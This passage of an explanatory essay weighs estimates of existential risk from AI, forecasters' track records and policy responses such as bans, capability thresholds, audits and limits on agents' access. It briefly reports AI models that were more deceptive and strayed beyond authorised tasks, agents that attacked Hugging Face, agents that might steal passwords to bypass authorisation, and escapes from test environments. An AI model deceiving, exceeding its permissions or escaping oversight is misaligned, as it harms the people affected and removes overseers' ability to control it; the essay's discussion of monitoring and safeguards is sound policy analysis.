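Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from the researchers' survey. People who attend a discussion of existential risk are likely to be worried already. The researchers' survey may be skewed in a similar way, because only 15% of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. People who are experts in building AI are also not necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential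 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

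The researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake. They expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, but it took about three.

These errors are a reason to give more weight to the possibility of rapid progress, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so we cannot use it to judge whether the worried or the unworried are right.

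*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument barely moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

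*Why They Disagree* compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk in a large collection of podcast interviews and found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, rather than in their values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle narrow such a dispute, though perhaps too late to be useful.

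### The case against using these probabilities

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. Their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, says that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: with records of similar events, with a tested theory, or with a good record of past forecasts. They think all three fail in this case.

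An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Superintelligent AI has no such group of similar cases. People have suggested the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but we cannot infer from either whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often the largest occur. They can also use physics to estimate how much dust such an impact would throw up and whether harvests would fail. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists.

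A forecaster's record is little help because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. On average, this worsens the forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0001. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never goes below 1%. Showing reliably from Brier scores that the other is better would take about a trillion questions.

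They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting tournaments. A figure quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* supports this suspicion. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common.

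Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is political: a government that restricts what people may build should be able to explain why to those burdened by the restriction, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not an explanation. Quoting a number can also hide a disagreement instead of resolving it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of that figure.

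### Why decisions imply a probability anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who reject these probabilities still rely on some of their own, since calling a risk "negligible" is already a vague estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

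Her main example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, when some newspapers were still predicting that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasts can help with an unusual crisis, but wars have many precedents, and the outcome was known within weeks.

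In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses a case with fewer past records. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far closer. However, the engineers knew the shuttle's parts and how they could fail, and AI developers mostly lack that kind of knowledge about their systems.

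Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict freedom. Both principles are reasonable, since ignoring a real risk of catastrophe and needlessly banning a useful technology would both do harm. The more a measure would restrict people or deprive them of benefits, the more evidence it should require.

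A simple calculation makes this exact. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. If p is the chance of catastrophe without the safeguard, it prevents on average

p × 0.5 × $100 trillion

of damage. That is more than $10 billion whenever p is above 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects the safeguard is acting as if p were lower than that, or as if the safeguard did not work, whether or not it ever writes down a number.

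In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These differ by a factor of eight, but both would justify this safeguard. If it cost $1 trillion instead, p would have to be above 2%, and the two groups would reach opposite decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore strongest against expensive measures. For cheap ones, even a very unreliable estimate may be good enough, provided there is some reason to think the measure reduces the risk.

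### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some people try to end the dispute with an argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument can seldom justify the tiny number it produces. A report that gives a one in a million chance of disaster is really giving the chance of disaster if its reasoning is sound. The full probability is

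P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true.

Suppose the report has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the chance of disaster is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's own figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making its calculation more precise would hardly help.

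A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The error can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity generates heat inside it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

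Physicists have faced this problem with particle accelerators. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider on Long Island would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of error. Two researchers did find a flaw in the analysis, but only after the collider had run for five years. The analysis had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but overlooked that people can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held, even though the argument for it was flawed.

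A second, independent analysis reduces the problem. Suppose it also gives a probability of one in a million and has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that both analyses are wrong is then one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster when both are wrong is still 1%, the total probability of disaster falls to about two in a million. Two analyses that share an assumption would give much less protection, because they could both fail for the same reason.

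The formula also lowers overconfident pessimistic estimates. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act. If an argument implies a 95% risk but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the overall risk is 50%. The adjustment matters less for moderate estimates, since a small chance of error barely changes a risk that is already 10%.

One objection is that the formula could forbid any action, even dropping a pencil, since no argument that an action is safe can be completely certain. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. People can describe how an uncontrolled AI system might cause a disaster, so this answer is not a reason to dismiss the risk from AI.

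A harder objection is that nobody has the numbers the formula needs. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, no model can calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong. The formula therefore does not give a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe, but it does show what someone would have to establish to claim that AI is safe. For example, if society would accept a risk of one in a million, a single argument for safety with a 1% chance of being wrong is enough only if the risk would still be below about one in 10,000 when the argument is wrong.

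### Prohibition, thresholds and resilience

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks. An enforceable ban would have to specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone together.

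Prohibiting AI means giving up the chance to learn from its failures, which makes sense if the first serious failure could be final. The case for prohibition therefore depends on AI being different in kind from other risks. If it isn't, people lose years of medical and scientific progress, and whoever enforces the ban gains a great deal of power. A ban in a few countries might also just move the work elsewhere.

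Capability thresholds allow development to continue until a system reaches a stated level of ability and then require stronger safeguards. Companies set many of these thresholds for themselves, as OpenAI did with its High and Critical levels for hacking, but governments have begun to add legal force. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now use the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

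In the United States, much of the new law comes from the states. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. At the federal level, six companies have promised in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December 2026 that their deadline is the end of that month.

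People who set thresholds assume that advanced AI needs special rules and that tests will reveal a danger while people can still respond. An audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but an auditor who only repeats the company's tests will probably miss any dangerous abilities the company missed.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm arises when AI is used, so governments have many chances to intervene after a system exists. Resilience can work even against dangers that nobody predicted, but only if institutions can still respond after each shock.

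Experts are divided about that assumption. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use. They gave a 24% chance that it would matter about as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter about as much as the rise of humans. AI could be that important without escaping control, but either of the last two outcomes would strain ordinary institutions much more than the first.

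### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

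The decision is good evidence that a test result can stop a valuable product, even in a very competitive industry. OpenAI gave something up, though a delay of a month or two is much easier to accept than abandoning a line of research. The failed tests measured the model's behavior rather than its capability, so a rule based only on capability might have allowed its release.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so outsiders cannot tell how close other models have come to failing, or whether the company would make the same choice if a rival were about to overtake it. An auditor with access to the results could determine at least how close those models came.

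Stopping a release also does not prevent a model from causing harm while the company uses it internally. Almost all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent in a test with real computers already counts as deployment. That is a fair use of the word, but then safeguards have to begin well before a product reaches customers.

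Governments have also acted after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The experts on the 2026 panel had just estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count toward that forecast because both models had already been released.

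### Measures that make sense on every view

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that a policy should also be helpful if the risk is high. Together, these conditions exclude some popular proposals. A ban on superintelligence would not do more good than harm if the risk is negligible, and encouraging companies to publish the weights of their strongest models would not be helpful if the risk is high.

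Limiting what agents can do passes both. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, makes the case in terms of intelligence I, knowledge K and control C, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents an agent's effect on the world as

I·K·C + K·C + C

If I is 1, K is 0.5 and C is 0.1, the total is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2. Halving the agent's intelligence (I) reduces the total only to 0.175, while halving its control (C) reduces it to 0.1. The formula is only a schematic assumption, but it shows why a mediocre agent with access to everything can be more dangerous than a brilliant one without any access.

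Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. When each experiment took a hundred times as long, as physical experiments might, even a perfect searcher needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. The simulated agents had to wait for authorisation, whereas real agents may steal a password. Companies would therefore have to enforce such limits in ways that agents cannot alter, and keep testing them.

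Monitoring AI agents during internal tests makes sense whether the risk is small or large, because it catches ordinary bugs and leaks and may also give early warning of a serious danger. Repairing vulnerable software, keeping manual controls for power and water, and preparing for pandemics would help even if the next attacker were a person or the next virus arose naturally. Whistleblower protections and independent audits cost little compared with building a frontier model, and they let outsiders check claims that only a company's staff could otherwise assess.

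Mandatory incident reports would also help with the dispute over probabilities. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against the smaller, more common accidents it predicts. If a company's analysis implies one escape from a test environment every ten years and five happen in the first year, something in the analysis is wrong. Regulators could find the error without waiting for a catastrophe, but only if companies have to report harmless escapes.
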